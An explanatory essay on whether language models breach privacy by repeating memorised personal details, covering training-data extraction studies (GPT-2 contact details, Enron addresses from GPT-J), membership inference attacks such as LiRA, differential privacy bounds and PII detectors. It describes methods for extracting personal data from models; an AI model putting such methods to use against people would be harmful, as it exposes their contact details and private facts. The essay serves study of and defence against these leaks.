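# Privacy and memorised training data: why repeating public personal details can still be a breach

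## How a language model comes to repeat personal text

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a text is likely to continue. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing. Much of this writing comes from the web, where people's names, home addresses, phone numbers, usernames and old forum signatures are common. Most of what a trained model produces is new text, but it occasionally repeats a stretch of its training text word for word, and sometimes that stretch contains somebody's personal details.

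Almost everyone would readily call it a breach of privacy if a language model repeated someone's secret details. The case is harder when the details were already publicly available online, and researchers disagree about it partly because they define privacy differently. Under the usual definition in machine learning, a model breaches privacy if it reveals anything about the particular texts it was trained on. Under another, only certain kinds of data count, such as identifiers and health facts but not an advert for wedding dresses. Under a third, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed and called contextual integrity, a breach occurs when information leaves the setting in which people shared it. All three definitions assume some facts about how models store and reproduce text.

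### From web pages to probabilities

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A sampling step picks one and adds it to the end, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model whose training data includes fairy tales, where the most likely token after "once upon a" is probably "time".

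The probabilities come from training. A model contains a very large number of adjustable values, its weights, and training is a long series of small changes to them. The training program takes a real document, compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that actually follows, and shifts the weights so that this token becomes more probable. The probability of a whole passage of n tokens is the product of the predictions along the way:

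P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the documents in the collection. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that, taken literally, the best possible solution to this task is to memorise the right next token for every beginning in the training set. Large models do assign an abnormally high probability to some training passages. Many people had assumed that memorisation was negligible because, on average, the models predicted their training text hardly better than text they had never processed, but this average hid the exceptions.

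The probability of reproducing a passage is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens. If the model gives the right token a probability of 90 per cent at every step, sampling will reproduce a fifty-token passage about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent it will do so about three times in five, and at 50 per cent practically never. Repeating a long passage word for word therefore requires a probability near 100 per cent at almost every step, which is unusual for ordinary prose, where many continuations are reasonable.

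One way a model comes to repeat a passage is by seeing it many times in the training data. *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (Carlini, 2020) gives an example. After "Mary had a little", a model will put most of its probability on "lamb". But if one training document repeated "Mary had a little wombat" many times, the model might predict "wombat" instead.

### Memorised text and extraction

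Memorised text is training text that someone could reproduce, exactly or nearly, from the trained model. Extraction means getting a model to output memorised text, on purpose or through ordinary use. Cooper and Grimmelmann limit "extraction" to the deliberate case and use "regurgitation" for any such output, whatever the user intended. The wider sense of "extraction" is more useful here because the user's intention may matter little to the person whose phone number the model outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann also point out that memorisation happens during training, so the text is already in the weights in some form before a user types anything.

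How close a copy must be to count is partly a matter of choice. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B, an early open model from Meta, the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. It had a 0.1431 probability, or about one in seven, of continuing with Fitzgerald's exact words. A version that differed only in its last punctuation mark was slightly more probable. Together with another near-copy, these had a combined probability of almost 0.36, so counting only exact matches misses a good deal. With OLMo 2 32B, a newer open model, 1.42 per cent of the tested Wikipedia sequences were extractable exactly and 2.57 per cent at least nearly, where "extractable" meant a probability of one in a thousand or more. The looser standard suits prose better than contact details, because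 changing one digit of a phone number makes it a different number.

Tests for memorisation can also overcount, because a model can reproduce text that is predictable or already in the prompt, even if the text was not in its training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on Wikipedia text from inside and outside OLMo 2's training data. When the endings were only ten tokens long, the model reproduced the outside text roughly 24 per cent as often as the inside text, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were not evidence of memorisation. They therefore claim memorisation only when the probability of a training passage exceeds the level that comparable unseen passages reach. For Llama 3.1 70B and fifty-token passages from books, that threshold was as low as 10⁻²⁷ for some titles. A probability just above it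 shows that the text left a trace in the weights, but it is far too small for anyone ever to see the model produce the text, so they reserve "extractable" for text that a realistic number of attempts is almost certain to produce.

When asked to continue "please send an email to", a model will nearly always write something shaped like an email address, but the address may not exist. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore distinguishes strings that only look like personal details from strings that match the training data. It reports an experiment with GPT-J-6B, an open model whose training data includes the published emails of the collapsed energy company Enron. The experimenters prompted the model 5,000 times with only an empty email header, without naming a target or supplying a clue. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different addresses that occur in the Enron emails.

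### Stored in the weights or fetched from the web

A current chatbot often has a search tool, and this creates a second route by which a stranger's phone number can reach the screen. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates three places where a system can hold information: the weights, which stay fixed once training ends; the context, meaning the text in front of the model during one conversation, including any page that a search has just retrieved; and external stores such as databases and logs. If a chatbot looks up a web page and copies a number from it, the number came through the context, and the answer is no evidence of memorisation. The user may see the same ten digits either way. (The routes can also join up later, since a company may use its logs to train the next model.)

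The difference between live search and memorised text matters most when somebody wants information removed. If the owner of a web page deletes it, a live search will eventually stop finding it, but the model's weights do not change. Carlini and colleagues found that the model they studied could output material that had since disappeared from the pages it came from. Engineers also cannot simply locate an item in the weights and delete it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of memory designs, illustrates the difficulty by asking where exactly in the weights a user's birthday is. The survey also describes methods for making a trained model forget particular items as still immature.

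### The contact details in GPT-2

Much of this discussion is based on a six-year-old study of GPT-2, a model that is tiny by present standards. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Deduplication means removing repeated passages or near-identical documents from training data. OpenAI had deduplicated this text only at the level of whole documents, so the same line could still appear a hundred times on one page or on several otherwise different pages.

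Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, some from an empty prompt and some from snippets of five to ten tokens taken from other web text. High probability alone was a poor guide to which samples were memorised, because GPT-2 also gives high probability to predictable text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or one phrase repeated many times. Comparing GPT-2's probability with other measures worked better. A sample was more likely to be memorised if GPT-2 gave it a high probability but a smaller model did not, or if a standard file-compression program could not shrink it much. This is a form of membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Using several such scores, the team picked 1,800 candidates, searched the web for each by hand, and had OpenAI check them against the original data, which confirmed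 that 604 were memorised.

The 604 memorised samples were a third of the candidates, but the team had chosen the candidates for looking suspicious, so that share doesn't apply to GPT-2's output as a whole. They were 0.1 per cent of all 600,000 samples. Nobody inspected the remaining samples, and the team call their figure an extremely loose lower bound. Most of the memorised text was material such as news, licences and error logs, but 46 examples contained the names of individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact information, half of it for businesses and half for private individuals.

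In the result the team considered most obviously sensitive, GPT-2 produced one person's full name, physical address, email address, phone number and fax number, all accurate, from a prompt that was little more than a repeated place name. The person was listed online as the contact for a software project, so the details were not secret, but they appeared in only a few documents. The team got the person's permission to use the example and masked part of the text in the paper.

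The researchers chose GPT-2 because its training data was public, so anything they extracted was already available through a web search. They say this removes most of the ethical risk, yet they also write that memorising this person's name and number "clearly (informally) violates privacy expectations". Because that judgement is informal, it leaves open which definition of privacy the output violates.

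### Three claims about privacy

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) studied how much repeated text standard training collections contain. They found that models trained on collections with the repeats removed emitted memorised text about ten times less often. Katherine Lee and her co-author Nicholas Carlini had also worked on the GPT-2 study. Privacy is not the paper's main subject and gets one paragraph, under future work in the closing discussion.

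The paper uses what it calls the standard definition of privacy, taken from earlier work on membership inference. Under this definition, privacy holds if a model reveals nothing "particular to the specific dataset it was trained on", compared with a different dataset drawn from a similar distribution. A footnote mentions the alternative, under which privacy depends on how sensitive the data is and the worry is that a model can reproduce personal identifiers or other "private data". The footnote adds, without argument, "Our definition is more expansive." The main text notes that models trained on datasets with repeated examples are especially sensitive to those examples, and that this is bad for privacy. It gives the example of personal data that is already public, which could violate the person's expectation of privacy if it turns up in a "different, surprising context".

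The developer's phone number fits that last description closely, but the paper's experiments do not settle whether the description amounts to a breach. Much of the memorised text looked innocuous to Lee and colleagues, but they counted every close match with the training data as a problem, whether it was a phone number or a stock phrase. They left it to others to separate harmful memorisation from harmless.

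The paragraph and its footnote contain three claims, and each needs a test of its own:

- Privacy holds if a model reveals nothing particular to its own training set, compared with another set from a similar source. This is the membership-based definition.
- That definition is more expansive than a sensitivity-based one, which protects only data of kinds listed as private.
- Personal data that is already public can still carry an expectation of privacy, and a model can violate it by producing the data in a different, surprising context.

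## Privacy defined by what a model reveals about its training set

Lee and colleagues took their definition of privacy from earlier researchers, who had adopted it after giving up a more demanding one. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) explain this change in a few paragraphs of *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, before presenting their attacks.

### Dalenius's demand

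In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should not let users learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without access to it. Shokri and colleagues restate this for machine learning, saying that a model should reveal no more about an input than the user could have known without the model. No useful model can meet this requirement.

The obstacle is what people already know from elsewhere. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, give the example of Terry Gross, an American radio host. Suppose her exact height is secret, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman learns very little from that alone, but can work out her height after looking up the Lithuanian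 average. This is possible even if Gross is not in the database.

Dwork and Naor prove that any useful release of data is open to the same trick. In a toy version of the proof, a person's secret is the four-digit code 4821, and the database's published answers will contain the digits 1390. Somebody who can see both in advance adds them digit by digit without carrying and writes the result, 5111, on a piece of paper. The paper alone is useless, because any code could have produced 5111. A reader who also has the published answers can subtract 1390 in the same way and recover the secret. The trick works whenever people could not have predicted the answers, and predictable answers would not be worth publishing. Adding random noise to the answers does not prevent it, as long as they remain useful.

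Encryption offers a very similar guarantee without this problem. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006), an earlier paper on the same result, explains the difference. The recipient of an encrypted message holds a key that an eavesdropper lacks, but no key can separate a database's intended analyst from an attacker, because they may be the same person.

### From everyone to the people in the training set

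Few attackers have exactly the right piece of information, and Dwork and Naor call their own example "arguably contrived". Shokri and colleagues give a more ordinary one. Suppose that training a model uncovers a strong link between people's visible features and a genetic predisposition to some disease. Anyone who knows of the link can then infer something about a stranger's genes by looking at them. By Dalenius's standard, the model has breached the stranger's privacy, even if the stranger never gave anyone data and the model's creator doesn't know they exist. Shokri and colleagues call this "spooky action at a distance". Using data from different patients would not have prevented it, because the link holds across the population and any decent sample would have shown it.

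Whatever a model reveals about the population also applies to the people in its training set, since they belong to that population. Shokri and colleagues therefore ask only what the model reveals about these people beyond that. This is the membership-based definition. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, describe the ideal as an algorithm that extracts information about the population and "nothing particular to the specific training data". Lee and colleagues use nearly the same wording.

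The distinction mattered in a dispute over the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau had added random noise to its figures to protect respondents. A group of researchers used the noisy figures to predict people's ethnicity from their surnames and neighbourhoods, tested the predictions on about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, and found them as accurate as predictions from the 2010 data. They took this as a sign that the new method might not protect privacy. Ten specialists, including Dwork and Naor, disagreed in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021). They compare the prediction to telling a 40-year-old smoker that he has a raised risk of cancer. Medicine established the link before he was born, without his records, and they write that to call the inference a breach is "to define science to be a privacy attack". They add that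 the ethnicity prediction is not tied to the person, since it changes if she moves across the country. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) raises the same objection to methods that compare what people knew before a release with what they know after it, because such a comparison counts any gain in general knowledge as a violation.

This is a convincing account of what a data holder can be responsible for, but it does not protect people from every harmful inference. If an insurer uses the link between smoking and cancer to turn the smoker away, he is harmed even if his own records played no part. Dwork and Naor acknowledge that a bad disclosure can still happen. They guarantee only that the presence of a person's data will not be the cause. Anyone who thinks that inferring a disease from a face is itself a privacy violation will need a different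 definition.

Memorised contact details are particular to the training set, because no general fact about software developers predicts one developer's fax number. If GPT-2 had learned only about the population, it would have needed an extremely lucky guess to produce the developer's details.

### Turning the definition into a game

To measure how much a model reveals about its training set, researchers use a game between a challenger and an attacker. In the version by Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, it goes as follows:

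1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some source of data and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On one side of the coin, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On the other, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same source.
3. The attacker receives the record, and may query the model and draw further samples from the source.
4. The attacker guesses whether the record was in the training set.

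The fresh record comes from the same source so that general knowledge of the population doesn't help the attacker. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) show in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that in their very similar game, the record alone carries no information about the coin. An attacker who understands the population perfectly but ignores the model will be right half the time, and can do better only by using the model.

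An attack's true positive rate is the share of members it flags as members, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags as members. If an attack flags 80 of 1,000 members and 10 of 1,000 non-members, the rates are 8 per cent and 1 per cent. Yeom and colleagues summarise an attack by the difference between the two rates, here 7 percentage points, which they call its advantage. Another common summary is the AUC (the area under a curve that plots one rate against the other). It equals the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

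An attack's overall accuracy can be badly misleading. The simplest attack classifies a record as a member of the training set if the model predicts it well. Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier and got 60 per cent of guesses right. But among the 1 per cent of images that the attack rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48 per cent of the time. The attack was good at recognising non-members but useless for identifying members. They therefore want researchers to report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent, because an attacker who can expose a few people with near certainty is more dangerous than one who does slightly better than chance on everybody.

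"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" introduces an attack called LiRA. The attacker trains many copies of the model, some with the record in question and some without, and scores how well each copy predicts the record. The scores form two bell curves, one for each group. The attacker then checks which curve better fits the real model's score. This corrects for the fact that some records are easy to predict even for a model that hasn't trained on them.

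Shokri and colleagues also trained imitation models for the original attack, which they aimed at commercial services that built classifiers from customers' data. With 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94 per cent against a model built by Google's service and 74 per cent against one built by Amazon's. Against a model of hospital discharges in Texas, it was over 70 per cent. With medical data, membership can matter in itself, because if a training set consists of patients with one disease, finding somebody's record in it reveals that they have the disease.

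### What differential privacy guarantees

Attacks can show that a model leaks, but a failed attack can't show that it doesn't, since the next attacker may be cleverer. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure that limits all attackers at once. Let M be a training procedure that makes some random choices. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible results,

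Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here ε (epsilon) is zero or more, and smaller values are stricter. At ε = 0 the record has no influence on the result. At ε = 0.1 it can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105, and at ε = 1 by a factor of at most 2.72. Since D and D′ can swap places, the same factor limits how far the record can lower a probability. Papers differ on whether "differ in one record" means adding or removing a record, as in Dwork's definition, or replacing one, as in Yeom and colleagues'.

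The limit on membership inference takes only a few steps. Pick a record x, let D′ be a training set without it, and let D be the same set with x added. An attacker looks at the finished model and either says "member" or does not. Whatever the attacker's method, there is some set of models that would lead to the answer "member". Call that set S. The true positive rate is then the probability that training on D gives a model in S, and the false positive rate is the probability that training on D′ does. The definition covers every S, including this one, so

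true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

The argument holds regardless of the attacker's computing power or side knowledge, even if the attacker knows every other record in the training set.

A patient count shows how the limit works. Suppose a clinic publishes how many of its patients have some condition, and an attacker knows the status of every patient but one. The true count is 100 without her and 101 with her. Before publishing, the clinic adds random noise to the count. The noise is as likely to be negative as positive, and the chance that it exceeds any given positive amount halves each time that amount rises by one. Dwork shows that such noise satisfies the definition. Because the chance halves, the factor e^ε is exactly 2, so ε is about 0.69. An attacker who wants at most a 1 per cent chance of accusing her when she is not in the count can accuse her only if the published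 figure is above about 105.6. If she is in the count, the figure is that high 2 per cent of the time, which is the most the limit allows. If the attacker first thought she was equally likely to be in the count or not, even this rare high figure raises the odds that she is only to two to one.

The protection this limit gives depends heavily on ε. With the false positive rate still at 1 per cent, the attacker can catch at most 1.1 per cent of members at ε = 0.1 and 2.7 per cent at ε = 1. At ε = 5 the factor is 148, which puts the limit above 100 per cent at that false positive rate, so it has no effect. An attacker who tolerates only one false positive per 10,000 non-members, however, could catch at most 1.5 per cent of members.

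Yeom and colleagues derive a related but looser bound, that an attacker's advantage is at most e^ε − 1. It follows from the ratio bound by subtracting the false positive rate from both sides. In the clinic's case the looser bound is 1, which even a perfect attack would satisfy, while the ratio bound still limits the attacker's true positive rate to twice the false positive rate.

The guarantee described so far is the strict, or "pure", form of differential privacy. A common relaxed form adds a small constant, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality, which lets the guarantee fail by that much. Researchers also audit training procedures by using the inequality to work backwards from an attack's success to a minimum value of ε. For example, if an attack identifies 10 per cent of training-set members at a 1 per cent false positive rate, ε must be at least 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.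 The guarantee as stated protects one record, and it weakens if a person's details occur in several.

### An average over the population or a promise about every record

The game and differential privacy can lead to different conclusions about the same model, although they are often treated as two versions of one idea. In the game, the challenger draws both the training set and the record at random, so the result is an average over the population. Differential privacy doesn't depend on a population, because its inequality must hold for every possible pair of neighbouring training sets, including very strange ones, and so for every possible record.

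A model might memorise one training record in every thousand and leak nothing about the rest. An attacker who flags only the memorised records has a true positive rate of 0.1 per cent and a false positive rate of practically zero. The attacker's advantage, the difference between the two rates, is a tenth of a percentage point, so by that measure the model looks almost perfectly private. Yet it cannot satisfy differential privacy at any reasonable ε, because the true positive rate would have to be at most e^ε times the false positive rate. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing two attacks. One identifies a known 0.1 per cent of people perfectly and guesses on the others, while the other is right 50.05 per cent of the time on anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker.

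A model that satisfies differential privacy with a small ε will also do well in the average game, but doing well in that game doesn't guarantee privacy for each individual. Lee and colleagues' comparison with a similar dataset is closer to the average game. The worst case is more relevant to memorised personal details, because confirmed memorised text was rare in GPT-2's output but included the developer's address.

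### How well the attacks work on language models

An ordinary training run comes with no differential privacy guarantee, so for most language models the evidence has to come from attacks. Several of the tests that once made published attacks look very successful were faulty. A popular benchmark called WikiMIA used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers trained a simple program to tell the two groups apart by counting words. Without using the language model at all, the program caught 94.7 per cent of the members at a 5 per cent false positive rate, far better than the best real attack. Wikipedia had changed between the two periods, so in terms of the game, the members and non-members did not come from the same source.

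*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) avoided the gap in dates by taking members from the training portion of the Pile, a large public text collection, and non-members from its test portion. With this split, the attacks did little better than guessing. But the two portions still differed somewhat, because deduplicating one against the other changes its make-up, and on some versions of the split a word-counting program reached an AUC of 0.86.

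Wang and colleagues found a neater solution using open models that come with copies saved partway through training and a record of the exact order of the training data. Since the developers shuffled the data beforehand, text from before and after a given point in training comes from the same source. For each of several Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, Wang and colleagues took a saved copy and used the text it had already trained on as members and the text that came later as non-members. Word-counting and similar programs did no better than chance at telling the two sets apart, as they should. Six published attacks did no better, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

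These results may mean that the models leak almost nothing about a typical document, or that the attacks are too weak to detect what they leak. None of the six attacks involved training whole sets of comparison models, as LiRA does, because that takes an enormous amount of compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did train such sets for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models with the same design as GPT-2, from 10 million to 1 billion weights, on random halves of a collection of web text, and ran LiRA with 128 comparison models for each attack.

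The attack worked, but not very well. When the models went through their data once, with the amount of data scaled to the size of the model, the AUC stayed below 0.7. The highest was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights, and the largest model had an AUC of 0.553. Repeated passes raised the AUC to 0.744 for a small model that went twice through half the data, compared with 0.620 for one pass through all of it. Predictions about individual texts were unstable, and many could flip with the random order of training. These models had little data for their size by current standards, about 20 tokens per weight where developers now often use thousands, so the results may not apply to current models.

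The most carefully controlled test so far is *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026), which used OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute had published everything needed to repeat a late stage of the model's training, covering 50 billion tokens. The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for subject area and for how hard they were to predict, and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data. They then repeated the stage with the same data in the same order, apart from the insertions. Unlike a real attacker, they could compare the result with a model that had trained on everything except the inserted documents, because the institute had released one.

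The main results are for 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document in each pair inserted once. The inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4 per cent of pairs, so a single exposure leaves a trace. Identifying a particular document was harder. With the twin model for comparison, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 but identified only 3.8 per cent of members at a 1 per cent false positive rate. A refined score raised this to 8.8 per cent. If only one document in 500 is a member, more than 99 in 100 of the documents that the basic attack flags will be false alarms. Without any comparison model, the attacks performed nearly as poorly as in Wang and colleagues' test.

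Some kinds of text were much easier to identify. An attacker who also had non-members from the same website, and set a separate threshold for it, identified 52 per cent of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5 per cent of scientific papers. Combining evidence across a collection also helps, and 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that somebody had trained on a set of documents. Most of a document's effect on the model fades as training continues, and documents from early in the stage kept at most about a fifth of their peak effect. But turning the model into a chat assistant preserved 89 per cent of the average effect.

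Scientific papers that were not in the training data also became more probable, because the model had trained on other scientific papers. This recalls Shokri and colleagues' argument about general facts. The gain was nearly twice the extra gain that a paper got from being in the training data. An attacker who compared a paper's probability before and after training, without also checking similar non-members, would mostly be measuring what the model had learned about scientific writing. Banaei and colleagues show that if the attacker uses Stack Exchange posts as the non-members, a set of 13 papers that the model never trained on looks like training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials.

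Membership inference can work much better on fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on a smaller, more specialised collection, often for several passes. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports an attack on a fine-tuned GPT-2 that identified 66.3 per cent of members at a 1 per cent false positive rate, compared with 17.5 per cent for an earlier method. The attacker needed only the original GPT-2 for comparison and did not have to train anything. The weak results for web-scale training therefore don't show that a hospital can safely fine-tune a model on its patients' notes.

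There is also a theoretical reason to treat weak results with caution. Haghifam and colleagues studied a much simpler task than language modelling, estimating an average from noisy data. They proved that, to succeed, an attacker sometimes needs far more samples from the population than the training set contains. Current attacks are not designed to benefit from that many samples. An attacker could collect enough text from the public web fairly easily, so existing audits may understate the risk.

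### Whether membership in a web crawl is a secret

All of this measures how well an attacker can learn that a document was in the training set. One could fairly object that this matters little for a model trained on much of the web. A hospital's list of patients is secret, but the presence of a public web page in a crawl of public web pages is not, and most people would have assumed it anyway. On this view, membership inference doesn't measure a loss of privacy, because what it reveals is harmless.

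Membership inference is still worth measuring when membership itself isn't sensitive. Shokri and colleagues consider an attacker who already has the whole record and learns that it was in the training set. They treat this as a sign that information has leaked through the model, and as a breach in its own right only "in some cases". Wang and colleagues argue that if an attacker can infer membership better than by guessing, the model must contain something about that particular record. Membership is also about the least a model could reveal, since it is a single yes or no. Yeom and colleagues prove that an attacker who can use a model to fill in a missing detail more accurately for people in the training set than for people outside it can also infer membership, but they don't prove the converse.

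A limit on membership inference also limits more harmful leaks. For example, suppose a ten-digit phone number occurs in a single training record. A model trained without that record might produce the number in answer to some prompt about once in ten billion attempts, the rate expected from blind guessing. If the developer trains the model with differential privacy at ε = 1, adding the record can raise this to at most 2.7 in ten billion. Even at ε = 10, which gives almost no protection against membership inference, the chance would be at most about one in 450,000. These limits are the same whether or not anyone regards the record's presence in the crawl as a secret.

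The reply is limited, because evidence that a text was in the training set doesn't show that anyone can extract it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, of which 713 were. They could not extract any of the 713 with a realistic number of attempts. For the easiest one, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of success. Membership scores also give little help to someone who is already trying to extract text. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, gave the model GPT-Neo the openings of 1,000 training passages, generated several possible endings for each, and used various membership scores to pick the right one. Most scores did about as well as choosing the ending to which the model assigned the highest probability, and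 the best did only slightly better.

Extracting a long, unpredictable string from a model is much stronger evidence of a leak than a membership score. Under the membership-based definition, the developer's contact details in GPT-2 clearly count as a leak, even though they were already online. But an error log that GPT-2 reproduces from a single web page counts just as much, even if it mentions no one.

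## Privacy defined by the sensitivity of the data

The sensitivity-based definition, which Lee and colleagues mention only in their footnote, treats certain kinds of data as private, typically identifiers such as passport numbers and facts about a person's health, finances or sex life. It reflects the fact that nearly everyone would mind a model repeating a home address more than an error log. Under this definition, a model breaches privacy when it discloses data of one of these kinds, whether or not the data came from its training set. Whether a disclosure counts as a breach therefore depends almost entirely on which kinds of data are listed as private.

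### Identifiers, personal data and special categories

Lawyers and engineers use three terms for what such a list might contain, and the terms are easy to confuse.

Personally identifiable information (PII) is the American term, and the one most engineers use, for details that identify a particular person, such as a name, an email address or a US Social Security number. It is not always clear which details count. Schwartz and Solove (2011) point out in *The PII Problem* that privacy law has no uniform definition of PII, and that someone with other data can often link seemingly anonymous details to a person.

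The European term, "personal data", is much wider. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines it as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (quoted in Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*). A remark about what Maria Rossi had for lunch is personal data if a reader can work out which Maria Rossi it concerns.

EU law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. *Data Is What Data Does* (Solove, 2024) lists the usual ones: race or ethnicity, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sexuality, and genetic and biometric data. Bank details are not among them, although California includes them in its separate list of "sensitive personal information".

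The software developer's phone number that GPT-2 produced is therefore PII and personal data, but not special category data. A diagnosis that can't be linked to a patient is none of the three, even though it is about health.

### The case for a list

The best argument for this definition is that it reflects how much harm a leak can do. A leaked card number can cost someone money and a leaked diagnosis can lead to someone losing their job, but a model that recites a software licence harms nobody. The membership-based definition, which requires that a model reveal nothing particular to its own training set, gives no way to rank these leaks.

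The list of sensitive data can also be based on risk rather than habit. The law professor Paul Ohm, in an article whose abstract the blog PogoWasRight reprinted, proposes using "threat modeling" from computer security to assess how much harm each kind of data could do. Legislators would then add the risky kinds to the list. Ohm suggests adding location data and some forms of metadata.

People also seem able to apply such a list consistently. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which researchers use to train and test programs that sort documents. In an earlier stage of the work, five people judged whether documents in two related collections contained sensitive data. Their agreement score was 0.918, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These annotators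 belonged to a small team with a set of types of sensitive data to look for, so the result doesn't show that members of the public would all write the same list.

This definition appeals to engineers mainly because it gives them a list of what to remove. A programmer can write code that deletes Social Security numbers and then count how many remain, but can't search a training set for "anything particular to this training set". Removing listed items before training is now common. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a paper on a large open training collection, mentions PII filtering as part of its standard preparation, along with filters for language and length.

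Filtering works very well for some items. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) examined the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a large collection of web text whose makers had replaced email addresses with placeholders. The placeholders appeared in 3.74 per cent of the sampled documents, while real addresses that the filter had missed appeared in only 0.009 per cent.

Removing sensitive details does not necessarily make the data less useful. Larson and Leach replaced each sensitive item in their collection with an invented one of the same type, in a matching typeface. A program that sorts documents gave each of 445 résumés the same label before and after the replacement. The invented values also help to hide real ones that the annotators missed, because a reader cannot assume that a plausible Social Security number is real.

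### What detectors catch and miss

The simplest detectors search for patterns of characters. A pattern for email addresses, for example, looks for a run of permitted characters, an @ sign and a domain name. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, improved on earlier patterns and added rules that throw out placeholders such as 123-456-7890 and check whether an area code exists. They ran the improved detector on the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. It flagged 16.4 million email addresses, of which about 12.6 million were real, judging by a hand-checked sample. Phone numbers were much harder to detect, and only about 278,000 of the 1.28 million flagged were real. The programming constant 2147483647, for instance, looks like a Dallas phone number because it starts with the area code 214.

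A detector's precision is the share of flagged items that are real, and its recall is the share of real items that it flags. Recall matters more for privacy because whatever a filter misses stays in the training data. Subramani and colleagues measured only precision, since measuring recall would mean reading whole documents by hand.

Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines patterns with a small language model that labels names and places. Its recall varies widely between tests. Larson and Leach found that it caught 97 per cent of the documents that contained a Social Security number, compared with 93 per cent for Google's detector, 77 per cent for Amazon's and 70 per cent for Microsoft's commercial service. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Presidio caught every Social Security number, but every system tested did badly on locations. *PIIBench* (2026), a benchmark that pools several datasets,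 uses F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect. Presidio scored highest, with only 0.14.

The main reason is probably that most private facts lack the fixed format of a Social Security number. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal detail. Their most sensitive tier contained the special categories, criminal offences and some identifying details such as dates of birth. Presidio's recall in this tier was 7 per cent, lower than for harmless details such as a person's city. The best detector, a general-purpose language model called Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a recall of 77 per cent, so it missed nearly one in four of the most sensitive items. Newer models may do better.

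A developer's own figures can also overstate how well a detector works. OpenAI reports an F1 of 96 per cent on a standard benchmark for its Privacy Filter, a small model that masks personal details. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), a paper by the makers of a rival detector, reports that the same filter had a recall of 64 to 67 per cent on legal and medical text, and a precision of only 25 to 27 per cent. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. In Vats and colleagues' test, the filter's F1 was 0.51 when any overlap with the right words counted and 0.17 when the match had to be exact, and an overlap is often good enough for masking a name. A more basic limit is that the filter's eight categories include names, addresses and account numbers, but not health, religion or sexuality.

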